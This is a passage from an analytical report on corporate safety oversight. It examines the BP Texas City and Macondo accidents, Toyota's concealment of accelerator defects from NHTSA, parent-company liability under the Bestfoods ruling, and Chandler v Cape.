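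The COMAH Competent Authorities' *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool*, a guide for the regulators who inspect major-hazard sites in Britain, draws on both BP accidents. Inspectors may ask whether a company's most senior person in Britain has the authority to make significant changes. Like the OECD's questions for company leaders, the guide favours a direct route to an overseas headquarters. According to the guide, good leaders look for problems themselves instead of relying on reports, and pick safety actions marked as complete at random to check that they were done. Such spot checks would have been useful at Texas City, where staff ticked off checks they had not made.

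### The Baker Panel and its monitor

In August 2005, before finishing its own investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP's board to set up an independent panel on safety management and culture at the company's North American refineries. The panel's eleven members included a retired admiral who had run the U.S. Navy's nuclear reactors and a union safety specialist who had worked at the Texas City chemical plant. BP could comment on the facts in the panel's report, but the panel alone decided the final content.

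The Panel found serious problems at all five of BP's American refineries and made ten recommendations. Most were about management, such as clearer accountability and better measures of process safety. Because BP might lose interest, the Panel also recommended that the company's board engage an independent monitor for at least five years, who would report to it annually on BP's progress, and that the board report publicly as well. In 2007 the board appointed Duane Wilson as the monitor. He was a retired refining executive who had served on the Panel.

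A monitor of this kind gives the board information that has not passed through the refinery's leader, the refining executives and the segment's managers. If one had existed in 2004, the three deaths that year would have been much harder to leave out. But BP's process safety audits of Texas City in 2001 and 2004 lasted a week each and looked mainly at management systems, without checking what people did in the units. A monitor has to visit the refineries and talk to operators to find that out.

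The monitor had no executive power, so he could tell the board that a repair was overdue but could not release the money for it or stop a unit from starting up. The board that received his reports had also appointed him. By contrast, BP's legal settlement with the workplace regulator required the company to retain a different outside expert for comprehensive process safety audits, but only at Texas City.

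The leader of the Texas City refinery had asked for money, and group executives had refused part of it. If directors had known about that dispute, they might have settled it differently. A monitor's reports would have made it hard for them to claim ignorance afterwards, but the decision would still have been theirs.

### What the refinery reforms left out

BP's exploration and production segment was responsible for drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, whereas the Panel had examined American refineries, which belonged to the refining and marketing segment. The Panel's recommendations and its monitor therefore did not cover the well. The Panel had written that it was "under no illusion" that the weaknesses it found were confined to BP. It urged other companies to compare themselves with its findings, advice that would also have suited BP's own drilling business.

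BP had reason to know this before either accident. In March 2004 its internal auditors in London reviewed 35 safety audits from the previous year, across businesses including exploration and production. They found poor understanding of major hazards and weak procedures for learning from incidents elsewhere in the group. The chief executive of the refining segment responded by telling business units to check compliance with the company's "Golden Rules", which were mostly about personal safety.

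Hopkins attributes Macondo partly to the same reporting lines. By his account, BP in 2010 was among the most decentralised of the large oil companies. Its engineers answered to line managers, and a reduced head-office staff could issue guidance without checking whether anyone followed it. He argues that this degraded the engineering decisions that contributed to the blowout. His reading is reasonable. Macondo shows that BP had not fixed the problem everywhere, but it is not evidence of whether the refinery reforms worked.

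At Macondo, there was also a gap between BP and its contractor, Transocean. JPT, a petroleum engineers' journal, reports the Chemical Safety Board's finding that the companies disagreed about who should specify the negative pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well before leaving it to see whether oil or gas leaks in. BP described its procedure as a broad guideline and expected the crew to do what it had done on earlier wells. Transocean said that detailed plans were BP's responsibility. The plan BP sent on 16 April 2010, four days before the blowout, contained no instructions for the test. A reporting line inside BP would not have closed this gap unless someone on it had the job of asking what the contractor understood.

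In September 2010 BP announced a central function called Safety and Operational Risk. It would place its own specialists in operating units around the world, including drilling projects, and audit those units against common standards. Its head would report to the group chief executive. Unlike the Baker Panel's monitor, the function would have authority to intervene in technical work. The design was close to what Hopkins had recommended, but the specialists were still employees, and the chief executive was also responsible for profit. The announcement shows what BP intended. A record of the projects that the specialists later stopped or changed would be stronger evidence.

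### The warning from the North Sea

Transocean, which was not part of BP, had its own problem passing information between rigs. On 23 December 2009 the crew of its Sedco 711 was preparing a well for production at Shell's Bardolino field in the North Sea. Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711* explains that the well was underbalanced, meaning its fluid exerted too little pressure to hold back the oil and gas below. A valve deep in the well was supposed to hold them back instead, but it failed. Dark liquid shot across the deck and workers ran for the lifeboats. The blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves that can seal a well in an emergency, worked, whereas the one on the Deepwater Horizon is believed to have failed (The Guardian, 2010).

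*A near miss for the North Sea oil industry* (Feilden, 2010) describes a nine-page internal review by Transocean that lists a series of errors and misjudgements by the crew. On 5 April 2010, more than three months after the near miss and fifteen days before Macondo, the company wrote a ten-page advisory that included the instruction "Do not be complacent" and told crews to stay focused on well control. According to JPT, an advisory from those weeks also said that drillers' written instructions should highlight underbalanced conditions, which the Deepwater Horizon's crew was about to create in its own well.

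Accounts differ on whether the warning reached the Deepwater Horizon. Fox News (2015) says the crew received it. A story republished by gCaptain, a shipping news site, says Transocean ordered critical changes to its policies, but that it was unclear whether these had reached the rig. The presidential commission on the oil spill reported in 2011 that Transocean had sent an advisory to part of its North Sea fleet on 14 April, and that by the company's own account neither this nor an earlier slide presentation had reached the rig. The different dates suggest that there were two documents, so the crew could have received the first and not the second. The commission's account of the later advisory is more reliable because it relies on an admission by Transocean against its own interest.

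Transocean replied that the North Sea event was irrelevant to Macondo because it had happened at a different stage of work, while the crew was completing the well, and a different barrier had failed. The commission called these differences largely cosmetic. Transocean was right about the equipment, and a bulletin about that valve would have been little use in the Gulf. But both crews had relied on a barrier because it had passed a test, and both were slow to notice that oil and gas were entering the well. Browning had used a similar argument to explain why Union Carbide did not send the Institute survey to Bhopal. Both companies pointed to differences in equipment, although the more useful part of each warning was about how people might respond when the equipment failed.

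## Toyota and its North American companies

Unlike BP, which left its sites largely to run themselves, Toyota kept the important decisions, including whether to recall a car, at its head office in Japan. Between autumn 2009 and February 2010 the company recalled over five million vehicles whose accelerators could stick or catch under a floor mat. Toyota had reports of sticking pedals from Europe by early 2009. Its staff in California reported the same fault to Japan that August, but they had no authority to order a recall.

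The crisis began with a crash near San Diego on 28 August 2009. A dealer had lent a family a car from Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand, with a rubber floor mat meant for a larger model. The mat trapped the accelerator at full throttle, and all four people in the car died.

Most of what is known about Toyota's response comes from two documents. *A Road Forward* (2011) is by the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel, seven outsiders whom Toyota appointed, led by Rodney Slater, a former US Secretary of Transportation. The panel studied how the company was organised, chose not to assign blame, and mostly found poor communication. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota accepted as true in 2014 when it settled a criminal fraud charge, describes what employees knew and what they deliberately hid.

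### Who could order a recall

Toyota owned several separate companies in North America, each with its own function. The main ones in this case were the following.

| Company or group | What it did | Safety information it handled |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Quality Engineering, part of the parent in Japan | Decided whether and when to recall vehicles | Reports from every region |
| The same group's California office | Monitored cars already on American roads | Inspections and tests |
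| Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A. | Sales and marketing | Dealers' reports and warranty claims |
| Toyota Motor Engineering & Manufacturing North America | Ran the factories | Design changes |
| Toyota Motor North America | Dealt with the regulator, from an office in Washington | The regulator's questions |

Each of Toyota's North American subsidiaries reported separately to the parent in Japan, and nobody was in charge of North America as a whole. The panel called the companies "silos". Dealers' reports, test results and the regulator's questions could all go to Japan, but no executive in North America was responsible for putting them together.

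Toyota's legal structure explains little about who reported to whom. The California office, for example, legally belonged to the manufacturing subsidiary, headquartered in Kentucky, but its staff answered to the quality group in Japan.

A carmaker must notify the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The five days start only when the company makes that determination, so a company that wants more time has a reason to keep calling the matter an investigation.

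### What Toyota knew about sticking pedals

An American supplier made some of Toyota's accelerator pedals with a plastic part that could cause them to stick when partly depressed. Reports from Europe in 2008 and early 2009 described "uncontrolled acceleration", and customers there thought the fault extremely dangerous. In early 2009 Toyota told its European distributors to replace any sticking pedal with one from another manufacturer. Quality Magazine reports that distributors in Russia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Turkey and Israel also received this information. Toyota's quality engineers had concluded, at least preliminarily, that the fault was a safety-related defect. That spring the company began changing the pedals on new European cars, and it planned to do the same in the United States in the autumn.

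By then, American staff were finding the fault in American cars. Around 4 August 2009, a dealer's technician reported a sticking pedal in a Camry. Around the day of the San Diego crash, the California office sent Japan a memorandum describing another case, in a Matrix, as "critical". In September, a worried employee at the sales company listed 39 warranty claims that he thought might have the same cause, and gave the problem the highest priority. Toyota reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car around 17 September.

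The U.S. Department of Justice does not say when American staff learned of the European reports, so they may have discovered the fault independently. Some employees of the manufacturing subsidiary knew by October that a new pedal was coming because they were preparing the factories for it, but they may not have been told about the complaints that led to it.

On about 5 October Toyota's engineers ordered the new pedal for American cars. They treated the change as urgent and wanted the old stock scrapped. About two weeks later, engineers and the leaders of the quality group in Japan cancelled the order. They had the subsidiary's staff tell the factories about the cancellation without putting anything in writing. Toyota later admitted that it did this to prevent NHTSA from learning about the fault.

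NHTSA then received the facts in pieces:

- **17 November 2009:** Toyota disclosed three sticking pedals in Corollas and several other reports. It left out the European cases, the cancelled order, the August cars and the list of warranty claims.
- **16 January 2010:** Toyota told NHTSA about the European reports and the changes it had made there.
- **19 January:** Toyota gave a presentation that omitted the August cases and dated the American design change to January 2010.
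- **21 January:** Toyota recalled 2.3 million vehicles, nearly five months after the memorandum from California. It still gave October as the date of the first American reports.
- **25 March:** Toyota submitted a timeline that included the August cases.

The quality group also controlled what the subsidiaries could tell others. In December it forbade the sales company to send dealers a bulletin on the fault and how to repair it. Toyota would have had to disclose such a bulletin to NHTSA. An employee who attended the January presentation read the European reports only afterwards, and reportedly exclaimed, "Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told."

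Toyota in Japan also received information about floor mats that it did not pass on. Toyota's own tests in autumn 2009 showed that the Corolla had no clearance between a fully depressed pedal and the floor, and an internal document classed a clearance of 10 millimetres or less as high risk. An engineer in California told Toyota in Japan that the Corolla was among the three worst models tested. Toyota left it out of that autumn's recall, which covered only the eight models NHTSA had named, and did not tell the regulator about the tests. It added the Corolla in January 2010, after NHTSA received more complaints.

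### How much central control explains

Akio Toyoda, the company's president, said that Toyota had "failed to connect the dots" between Europe and the United States. That may be true of the early months of 2009, but by 12 November the leaders of the quality group knew about the European fault, several of the American cases and the cancelled order. They had seen the connection and were discussing how little to tell NHTSA.

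The panel has better evidence of slow communication in two cases where nobody is known to have hidden anything. In 2000 Toyota recalled a Lexus model in Britain because the driver's mat could rotate and interfere with the accelerator. The panel thought that if Toyota had shared information better, its American staff would probably have heard about the recall and looked harder at how pedals and mats interacted. The second case is a software fault in the 2007 Camry. Japanese drivers complained that the engine was "knocking", and Toyota corrected the software in Japan in about August 2006. American drivers described the same fault as "hesitation". The correction took almost two years to reach their cars because engineers were slow to recognise that both groups were describing one problem.

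In the Camry case, nobody recognised the American complaints that were sent to Japan, and a repair that already existed in Japan did not reach America. A Toyota executive told Congress that most information had flowed one way, from the regional markets to Japan. Another obstacle, according to Toyoda, was that headquarters had received information from abroad through separate channels for different functions.

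Toyota also made decisions by consensus, consulting everyone affected before it acted. The panel acknowledged that this could produce better solutions and faster implementation, but thought it too slow for a company of Toyota's size in an emergency. It concluded that Toyota relied too much on central control and should give its regions more authority.

The sticking pedals partly support that conclusion. Staff at the American sales company urged their colleagues to act in September 2009, and an executive in America with the power to order a recall might have listened to them. But American managers were not always keener on recalls than their Japanese colleagues. In 2007 Toyota had persuaded NHTSA to accept a recall of 55,000 floor mats, with no change to the cars. In an internal presentation, the Washington office listed this as a success that had saved more than $100 million. Local authority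 would have helped only if the person who held it cared more about the hazard than about the cost of a recall.

Toyota's experience also complicates Hopkins's argument for central safety specialists. The California office had something close to the reporting line he recommends, since its staff answered to a technical group at head office rather than to an American sales or factory manager. Serious warnings did reach Japan through this line. But the people at the top of it also decided on recalls and set Toyota's negotiating position with NHTSA, which in autumn 2009 was to admit no vehicle defect and keep any recall small. If they held back a warning, it had no other official route. Central specialists can set standards for every region without having sole authority over recalls. The panel's proposals went in that direction, with a safety officer in each market reporting to one global safety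 executive who would keep the other markets informed.

### Complaints from outside the company

The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel found that Toyota took problems more seriously when its own people discovered them than when outsiders did. Any assembly-line worker could pull a cord to stop production when a fault appeared, but customers, regulators and independent testers had no similar way to raise an alarm, and the company was often sceptical of their complaints.

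The panel suspected that Toyota's manufacturing philosophy was partly responsible. One of its principles was that the right process produces the right results. An employee who believes this, and believes Toyota's process is right, will tend to conclude that an unhappy customer has made a mistake. The philosophy also told managers to go and see a problem for themselves, but in the 2007 floor mat investigation it was NHTSA that surveyed 1,986 Lexus owners, 59 of whom said their car had accelerated unintentionally.

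In 2001, owners of that year's Camry sent NHTSA 4 complaints about speed control. In 2002, owners of the redesigned 2002 model sent 29. Adjusted for the number of cars insured, the rate rose from 4 to 18 complaints per 100,000 vehicles a year. Insurers received 8,463 collision claims per 100,000 of the same 2002 cars, so anyone looking for a defect in the claims alone would have missed the change. The complaints did not prove a defect, since many concerned rough gear changes or surging engines. They were also few enough to dismiss easily, but they were a good reason to investigate.

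Responsibility for safety was also unclear. Toyota treated safety as part of quality and as everybody's job. When the panel asked which executive was in charge of it, Toyota named someone whose official biography did not mention safety.

### The panel as an independent safety board

Toyota announced the panel in March 2010 and named Slater as its chair. Toyota (2010) said he played an important part in choosing the other six members, though the panel's charter also required Toyota's North American management to approve them. The company paid their fees and could decide whether to extend their two-year terms. The six included a former head of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin and a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, neither of whom was likely to depend on Toyota for a living.

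The charter promised members full access to information about safety procedures, and to Toyota's president when needed. Members visited factories, test tracks and dealers, and could read documents and testimony from lawsuits against the company. They also met NHTSA officials, consumer groups and some of Toyota's critics, so some of what they heard did not come through Toyota's managers.

Even so, the report does not mention the cancelled pedal order. The panel had decided not to investigate any particular recall, so it may never have seen the evidence or may have thought it irrelevant. That decision made it easier for Toyota to cooperate, but it also meant that the panel recommended better communication to a company whose quality leaders had deliberately withheld information.

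The charter also asked the panel to assess tests of Toyota's electronic throttle, which some people blamed for the incidents. The panel could have commissioned its own study, but its report relied on work by Exponent, a consulting firm Toyota had hired, and by federal investigators. NASA, whose engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software for NHTSA, found no electronic cause of the large throttle openings. NHTSA found no cause in the vehicles beyond the mechanical ones Toyota's recalls had already addressed. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consulting firm, criticized the agencies' data and gaps in the testing. Its head, Sean Kane, said in CNNMoney's *Panel* (2011) that the agencies had unduly discounted evidence of electronic causes and removed too much from the published reports. His firm advised injury lawyers, who stood to gain if he was right. The evidence that Toyota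 concealed the pedal and floor mat problems doesn't depend on whether the electronics were also at fault.

The panel could only advise, but Toyota adopted some of its ideas. In April 2011, the company appointed a chief safety technology officer for the whole group on the panel's recommendation. Toyota had already begun other reforms, including appointing a chief quality officer for North America with a direct line to Toyoda, according to its *2010 Year-End Progress Report*. Toyota also said that it had given its North American operations more autonomy over recalls. The panel wrote only that North American executives were now directly involved in recall decisions, which is weaker than having the power to make them.

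Two of the panel's larger suggestions were still open when it reported in 2011: that Toyota consider appointing a single chief executive for North America and a director from one of its main regions abroad. Toyota had just cut its board from 27 members to 11, all of them executives from the parent in Japan. The report mostly records what Toyota had announced, because the panel planned to spend its second year checking whether the reforms worked. According to Just Auto, Toyota said in 2014 that it had strengthened regional autonomy and sped up decisions, but this was the company's own account, given as it settled the criminal case.

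The settlement gave a monitor far more power than the panel had. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), the company paid $1.2 billion, and prosecutors suspended the fraud charge for three years on condition that it kept to the agreement. Prosecutors chose the monitor, and Toyota had to adopt every recommendation unless it objected and they agreed. The monitor could copy company records in the United States, interview staff there and sit in on meetings. The monitor's tasks included checking that information about American accidents reached Toyota's engineers and its senior quality and safety executives for North America. But the monitor could not review whether Toyota's decisions under the recall laws were correct, and Toyota had to make only its best efforts to provide documents held in Japan.

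## The Bestfoods ruling and studies of pollution by subsidiaries

Toyota's parent company paid the $1.2 billion because its own staff in Japan had hidden the faults. When the harm comes from a subsidiary's plant, the parent can often avoid paying. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* on when a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. The ruling protected parents much more than before in some states but changed little in others, so economists could compare how subsidiaries ran their plants in the two groups of states afterwards.

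### The plant at Muskegon

From 1965 to 1972 Ott Chemical ran a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. It was a wholly owned subsidiary of CPC International, a food group that later renamed itself Bestfoods. The plant then had two more owners, and the US government and the state of Michigan eventually spent about $90 million, including interest, cleaning up the site, according to *Federal Court Holds Parent Corporation Not Liable At Ott-Story Site*, a note by the law firm Honigman.

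They sued under a 1980 law usually called Superfund, which makes anyone who "owned or operated" a polluting site responsible for the cleanup cost. Ott no longer existed, so the main question was whether CPC had operated the plant. The trial judge thought it had, because CPC had chosen Ott's directors and put its own officials in the senior jobs, and another CPC official had helped shape Ott's environmental policy. An appeals court disagreed.

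The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods et al* (1998) sets out two ways to make a parent pay:

1. **Piercing the corporate veil.** A court ignores the legal separation between the companies because the parent misused it, most notably for fraud. The parent then answers for what its subsidiary did.
2. **Direct operation.** The parent itself managed, directed or conducted the plant's work on leaks and waste disposal, or its decisions about complying with environmental rules. The parent then answers for what it did itself.

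To count as directly operating a plant, a parent must have run the plant itself, not just controlled the subsidiary. The distinction is subtle when a subsidiary has only one plant. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, counsel pointed out that Muskegon had been Ott's only activity for three years, and that Ott owned just one other plant after that.

In his paper *United States v. Bestfoods*, the lawyer George Hopkins (1999) describes what a parent may do without becoming an operator of its subsidiary's plant. It may monitor the subsidiary's performance, supervise its budgets and set general policies. Courts are to presume that someone who holds posts in both companies is working for the subsidiary when dealing with its plant. Only conduct that is "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight" makes the parent liable. Hopkins complains that the Court never said where these norms come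 from.

### Inspecting is safer than intervening

Under *Bestfoods*, a parent can learn a good deal about a hazard without becoming liable for it. In a later Michigan case, *Datron v. CRA Holdings*, a parent's safety director had inspected its subsidiaries' plants twice a year, and the court treated this as normal oversight. The OECD suspects that some parent companies' boards avoid looking into safety for fear of liability, but this would gain them little under Superfund. English courts, by contrast, treat a parent's knowledge as one possible ground of liability.

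Acting on what an inspection finds is riskier for the parent. Suppose an engineer from the parent discovers a leaking waste tank. Reporting the leak to the plant's managers is oversight, but taking charge of the repair looks more like operating the plant. If the engineer has no post at the subsidiary, the parent can't rely on the presumption about shared staff. A parent that wants to limit its liability therefore has a reason to report the problem and do nothing more, even when its own staff know best how to fix it.

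An appeals court soon faced this problem in a case about a town dump in Brighton, Michigan. The township had repeatedly paid for repairs, fire protection and bulldozing, and had arranged maintenance when the dump's owner "proved unequal to the task". One judge thought these facts might make the township an operator, but another disagreed because the township neither hired nor supervised the workers. The court sent the case back for more findings. A parent company's lawyer could reasonably conclude from the case that helping a struggling subsidiary with its waste risks liability, even though the township was not a parent company.

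When the Bestfoods case returned to the trial court, the government relied on memos by G. R. D. Williams, a CPC lawyer who coordinated environmental matters across the group. Williams had demanded that Ott get his approval for all its environmental decisions, and had urged it to delay installing pollution controls. According to Honigman, the court ruled in 2001 that CPC was not liable, partly because Ott "generally did not comply with such requests". CPC was therefore better off legally because Ott had ignored Williams. But since Williams had wanted to delay the controls, the case also shows that a parent's involvement does not always make a plant safer.

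The ruling also complicates Andrew Hopkins's proposal to give head-office specialists authority over technical safety at the sites. If the sites belong to subsidiaries, a court might see that authority as evidence that the parent runs the sites' environmental work. To avoid this, George Hopkins suggests that anyone from the parent who works on a subsidiary's operations should also hold a post there. The specialist can then intervene as an officer of the subsidiary.

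### A safeguard the owner won't buy

These invented numbers illustrate the incentive not to spend money on safety. A subsidiary worth $20 million runs a plant with a 2% chance each year of an accident costing $100 million. A safeguard costing $0.8 million a year would cut that chance to 1%.

Gain to society: 1% × $100 million = $1 million a year

Gain to the owner: 1% × $20 million = $0.2 million a year

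Society gains $0.2 million a year from the safeguard after paying for it. But the owner, who can lose only the subsidiary, would spend $0.8 million to save $0.2 million. The owner would recover the cost only if the subsidiary were worth at least $80 million. Taking dividends out of the subsidiary makes the safeguard even less worthwhile for the owner.

Now suppose there is some chance, *q*, that a court would make the parent pay the remaining $80 million of damage.

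Gain to the owner = 1% × ($20 million + *q* × $80 million)

The safeguard pays for itself if *q* is at least 75%. A ruling that lowered *q* from 80% to 10% would reduce the owner's gain from $0.84 million to $0.28 million, and a parent that cared only about money would stop buying the safeguard.

The same reasoning applies to finding out about the hazard. Suppose that only one plant in four has the fault that the safeguard corrects, and that a study would show whether a given plant has it. The safeguard does nothing at a plant without the fault, so it isn't worth installing without knowing whether the fault is there. For society, the study has a 25% chance of leading to a net gain of $0.2 million a year, so it is worth paying up to $50,000 for each year that the result stays valid. The study is worth nothing to the owner, who would not install the safeguard even if the study found the fault.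 It might even harm the owner, since the report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

Limited liability still leaves the owner some reason to look for hazards. If the safeguard cost only $100,000 a year, the owner would install it on learning of the fault, and the study would be worth $25,000 a year to the owner. Limited liability removes the reason to look for hazards that would be expensive to fix. Real parent companies also care about their reputation and the plant's products, and regulators can order a safeguard.

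Oren Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a response to the first of the studies below, suggests several remedies that would not change limited liability. One is to require polluting companies to carry insurance, as the United States already does for some ships. In the example, an insurer that covered the whole $100 million and charged only its expected losses would charge $2 million a year without the safeguard and $1 million with it. The owner would save $1 million by spending $0.8 million on the safeguard. The insurer would also have a reason to want the hazard study, because it could not set the premium without it. Sussman also suggests letting regulators shut a plant once its owner has too little capital to pay for a cleanup. He points out that a company with no parent can also leave a bill it cannot pay.

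### A comparison between courts

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) tests whether companies respond to this incentive. The test was possible because the federal appeals courts, each of which covers several states, disagreed before 1998 about when a parent counted as an operator.

| Test before 1998 | When the parent had to pay as an operator | Appeals courts | Share of plants studied |
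|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to control | It had the power to control the polluter | Fourth, Eighth, Ninth | 28.5% |
| Actual control | The subsidiary did not act independently | First, Second, Third, Eleventh | 22% |
| Veil-piercing | The parent had abused the corporate form | Fifth, Sixth, Seventh, Tenth | 49.5% |

Bestfoods abolished the two broader tests, which gave parents with plants in the areas that had used them protection that parents with plants elsewhere mostly had already. Akey and Appel compared how pollution changed at the two sets of plants. If it had risen by 3% at the first set and fallen by 2% at the second, for example, this method would put the effect of the ruling at about 5 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the ruling, pollution would have changed by the same percentage at both sets.

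The data covered 1994 to 2003 and came from reports that plants must make to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release. The 6,953 parents had an average of 2.8 plants each. The main comparisons were between plants with the same parent and allowed for year-to-year changes in the use of each chemical, so a parent's general financial problems or falling demand for one solvent should not have affected the result.

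After the ruling, releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, the rise was about 17%. Releases of chemicals known to harm people increased about as much as releases of other chemicals.

The plants also did less to prevent pollution, in that they became less likely to report improvements to their production processes, such as modified equipment or piping. Akey and Appel put this fall at 15% to 17% in their introduction and at 16% to 35% in their detailed results. Only about one report in twenty recorded such an improvement before the fall, so a small drop in the number of projects is a large percentage drop. Akey and Appel found no change in operating practices, which include maintenance schedules and record keeping. This fits the example above, in which the owner gives up the expensive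 safeguard but would still buy a cheap one. Record keeping is also the closest thing in the study to information about hazards, and there is no sign that it got worse.

The paper examines several other explanations for the extra pollution:

- **Local conditions.** A weak economy or a change in public attitudes should have affected every plant in the area. Plants without a parent company showed no increase. The result also held when the comparison used only neighbouring states on either side of the legal divide.
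- **Higher production.** Neither output nor employment rose noticeably.
- **An existing trend.** The gap between the two sets of plants was fairly flat before the ruling and started to widen after it.
- **Shifting chemicals between plants.** Parents might have moved dirty work to the states where they had gained protection. But releases also rose when Akey and Appel added up each parent's use of a chemical across its plants.

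Plants without a parent showed no change, which is the most persuasive of these results because a ruling about parents should not have affected them. The increase also came from subsidiaries with weaker credit scores, where limited liability ought to matter because a parent needs protection only from bills its subsidiary can't pay. Parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities also accounted for much of the effect. Akey and Appel warn that the plants in these smaller comparisons differed in other ways.

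Akey and Appel count the Seventh Circuit among the courts that took a narrow view of parents' liability, but George Hopkins lists it among those that took a broad one. This probably matters little, because Akey and Appel still found an increase when they repeated the analysis leaving out each court in turn. A harder problem is that the plants reported their own emissions. If parents worried less about lawsuits, some plants may have reported more honestly rather than polluted more. But prevention work also fell, so more honest reporting is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

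The study also does not show what happened in the long run. Sussman, who calls it carefully executed, suspects that lawmakers and regulators may have responded to Bestfoods after the years the study covers.

### Pollution further down the ownership chain

Akey and Appel studied whether plants had a parent, but not how many layers of ownership separated them from it. In *Sweeping it under the rug*, Lee and Bansal (2024) worked out the position in the ownership chain of about 7,400 business sites, from offices to factories, belonging to the 67 largest chemical groups with headquarters in the United States. Dow, for example, had 33 American subsidiaries in five layers in 2013, with Union Carbide in the first layer below the parent.

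According to a summary by the Strategic Management Society, only 6% of the sites did heavily polluting work, and these were mostly far from the parent. Each additional layer between a site and the parent was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. This figure is not comparable with Akey and Appel's much smaller one, because they followed the same plants through a change in the law, while the 39% compares plants at different depths, which may differ in many other ways.

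Lee and Bansal's explanation is that parents place polluting work in subsidiaries lower in the group to protect themselves from liability. A court usually needs evidence that the parent took an active part in the subsidiary's operations before making it pay, and this evidence is harder to find when there are several companies between them. Bansal adds that distance makes it "easier to justify" the parent's ignorance. If she is right, some parents benefit from the poor flow of information that safety specialists try to improve.

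The best support for this explanation comes from differences in state environmental rules. When the parent's home state had weak rules, a heavily polluting site was about as likely to belong to the parent as to a lower subsidiary, but when the rules were strict, the probability rose with every step away from the parent. Lee and Bansal report that strict rules in the state where the subsidiary operated had a similar effect.

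Still, the finding is an association, and groups have other reasons for having layers. Many American companies turned divisions into subsidiaries after a 1986 tax reform made it cheaper to move capital from subsidiaries to parents. Acquisitions could produce the same pattern, since a group that buys an older competitor may leave the competitor's factories in the subsidiaries that already owned them. It is less clear why either would produce a steeper pattern for parents in strict states, unless groups in those states also tend to be older or to buy more companies.

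Even if depth does cause pollution, this could be because parents know less or because they care less. Lee and Bansal set out to extend a 2012 study by Prechel and Zheng, which found that groups with more layers polluted more. Prechel and Zheng offered both explanations: parents may neglect polluting subsidiaries because limited liability protects them, or complicated structures may make subsidiaries hard to monitor. They could not tell which was more likely. Knowing where the polluting sites are in a group does not show which explanation is right either, because a parent could put a factory four layers down and then either watch it closely or forget about it.

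The right remedy depends on the explanation, because better reports would not change how a parent behaves if it knows about the pollution and has no reason to pay for reducing it. Parents in the United States have little excuse for not knowing how much their subsidiaries pollute, because the EPA's database lists each plant's releases by chemical and names its parent. An executive could look up the figures without asking the subsidiary, but could not learn from the database whether a storage tank was about to fail.

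### Making parents publish more

Requiring parents to report publicly on the whole group is one way to make them pay attention. Cascino and Correia (2025), in *Behind the Corporate Veil*, studied countries that introduced such rules for environmental, social and governance matters, using a sample of 14,551 listed parents and 149,301 subsidiaries between 2007 and 2022. Among subsidiaries in the same country, they compared those whose parent's home country had adopted a reporting rule with those whose parent's home country had not done so by then.

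After the rules came in, incidents rose at subsidiaries but fell at their parents, and the total for the group fell. The rules therefore seem to have done some good overall, but people living near the subsidiaries may have been worse off. The rise at subsidiaries was larger in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where courts were less likely to make a parent pay. It came mainly from groups that were short of money, and it was larger at factories than at shops.

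Cascino and Correia think that groups moved some of their irresponsible activities to subsidiaries. They found that subsidiaries began to use their equipment and staff more intensively, as one would expect if production had moved there. Parents also became more likely to sell risky subsidiaries that added little to the rest of the group. A sale removes later incidents from the group's total but doesn't necessarily prevent them, so part of the improvement may have come from selling subsidiaries rather than preventing incidents.

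The incident counts come from RepRisk, a company that collects critical news stories and other public reports. It ignores companies' own sustainability reports, which avoids counting an incident merely because the new rules made a parent disclose it. But news coverage is uneven. RepRisk recorded an incident in about 13% of the years observed for groups but only 0.6% of those for subsidiaries, perhaps because journalists rarely write about small private companies. The new rules might also have drawn journalists' attention to subsidiaries, though more attention alone would not explain why incidents fell at the parents. RepRisk also counts bribery and tax evasion as well as pollution and unsafe work, so a rise in incidents does not always mean a rise in physical danger.

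Reporting rules could improve hazard awareness too, because a parent has to collect information before it can publish it. Cascino and Correia cite earlier research suggesting that companies find things to improve while they prepare to comply. But they note that parents may lack detailed information from their subsidiaries, some of which don't write such reports themselves. DSV, a Danish transport group, has said it is "challenging to collect data" across a large and scattered organisation. If a subsidiary never measured something, the figure its parent publishes for the whole group can be wrong.

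None of the three studies measured what anyone knew about the hazards. A more direct study would ask plant managers and the parent's executives the same questions about a plant's hazards and see whether their answers agreed less often when there were more corporate layers between them. It could also compare injury rates, although Texas City had its best injury rate shortly before the explosion. Akey and Appel mention research linking companies' financial distress to worker safety, but that research is about a shortage of money, which can also affect a company with no parent.

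## Court rulings on what a parent company knew

David Chandler loaded bricks at a works in Uxbridge, near London, for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962. Another factory on the site made asbestos board in a building with open sides, and the dust drifted to where he worked. Some fifty years later he developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. His employer, Cape Building Products, no longer existed, and its insurance had not covered the disease, so he sued its parent, Cape plc, and won. In *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), the Court of Appeal upheld the judgment and set out when a parent owes a duty of care to a subsidiary's workers. The conditions depend largely on what the parent knew, whereas the American pollution rule in *Bestfoods* depends on what the parent did at a plant.

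### Cape and the asbestos dust

Cape knew the Uxbridge factory well because it had made asbestos board there itself until 1956, when it sold the business to its subsidiary. It had kept statistics on asbestosis among the Uxbridge workers since 1945. Its medical adviser, Dr Smither, was researching the link between dust and lung disease. In October 1961, while Chandler was working on the site, Smither visited Uxbridge about a worker with asbestosis. He then asked the government's factory inspector whether the rules required such a worker to leave the dusty air altogether.

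The Court of Appeal listed four conditions under which a parent may owe the duty, and found that Cape met them all.

1. **The two companies' businesses are the same in a relevant respect.** Cape made asbestos products at its own factories, and the Uxbridge factory used the methods Cape had introduced there.
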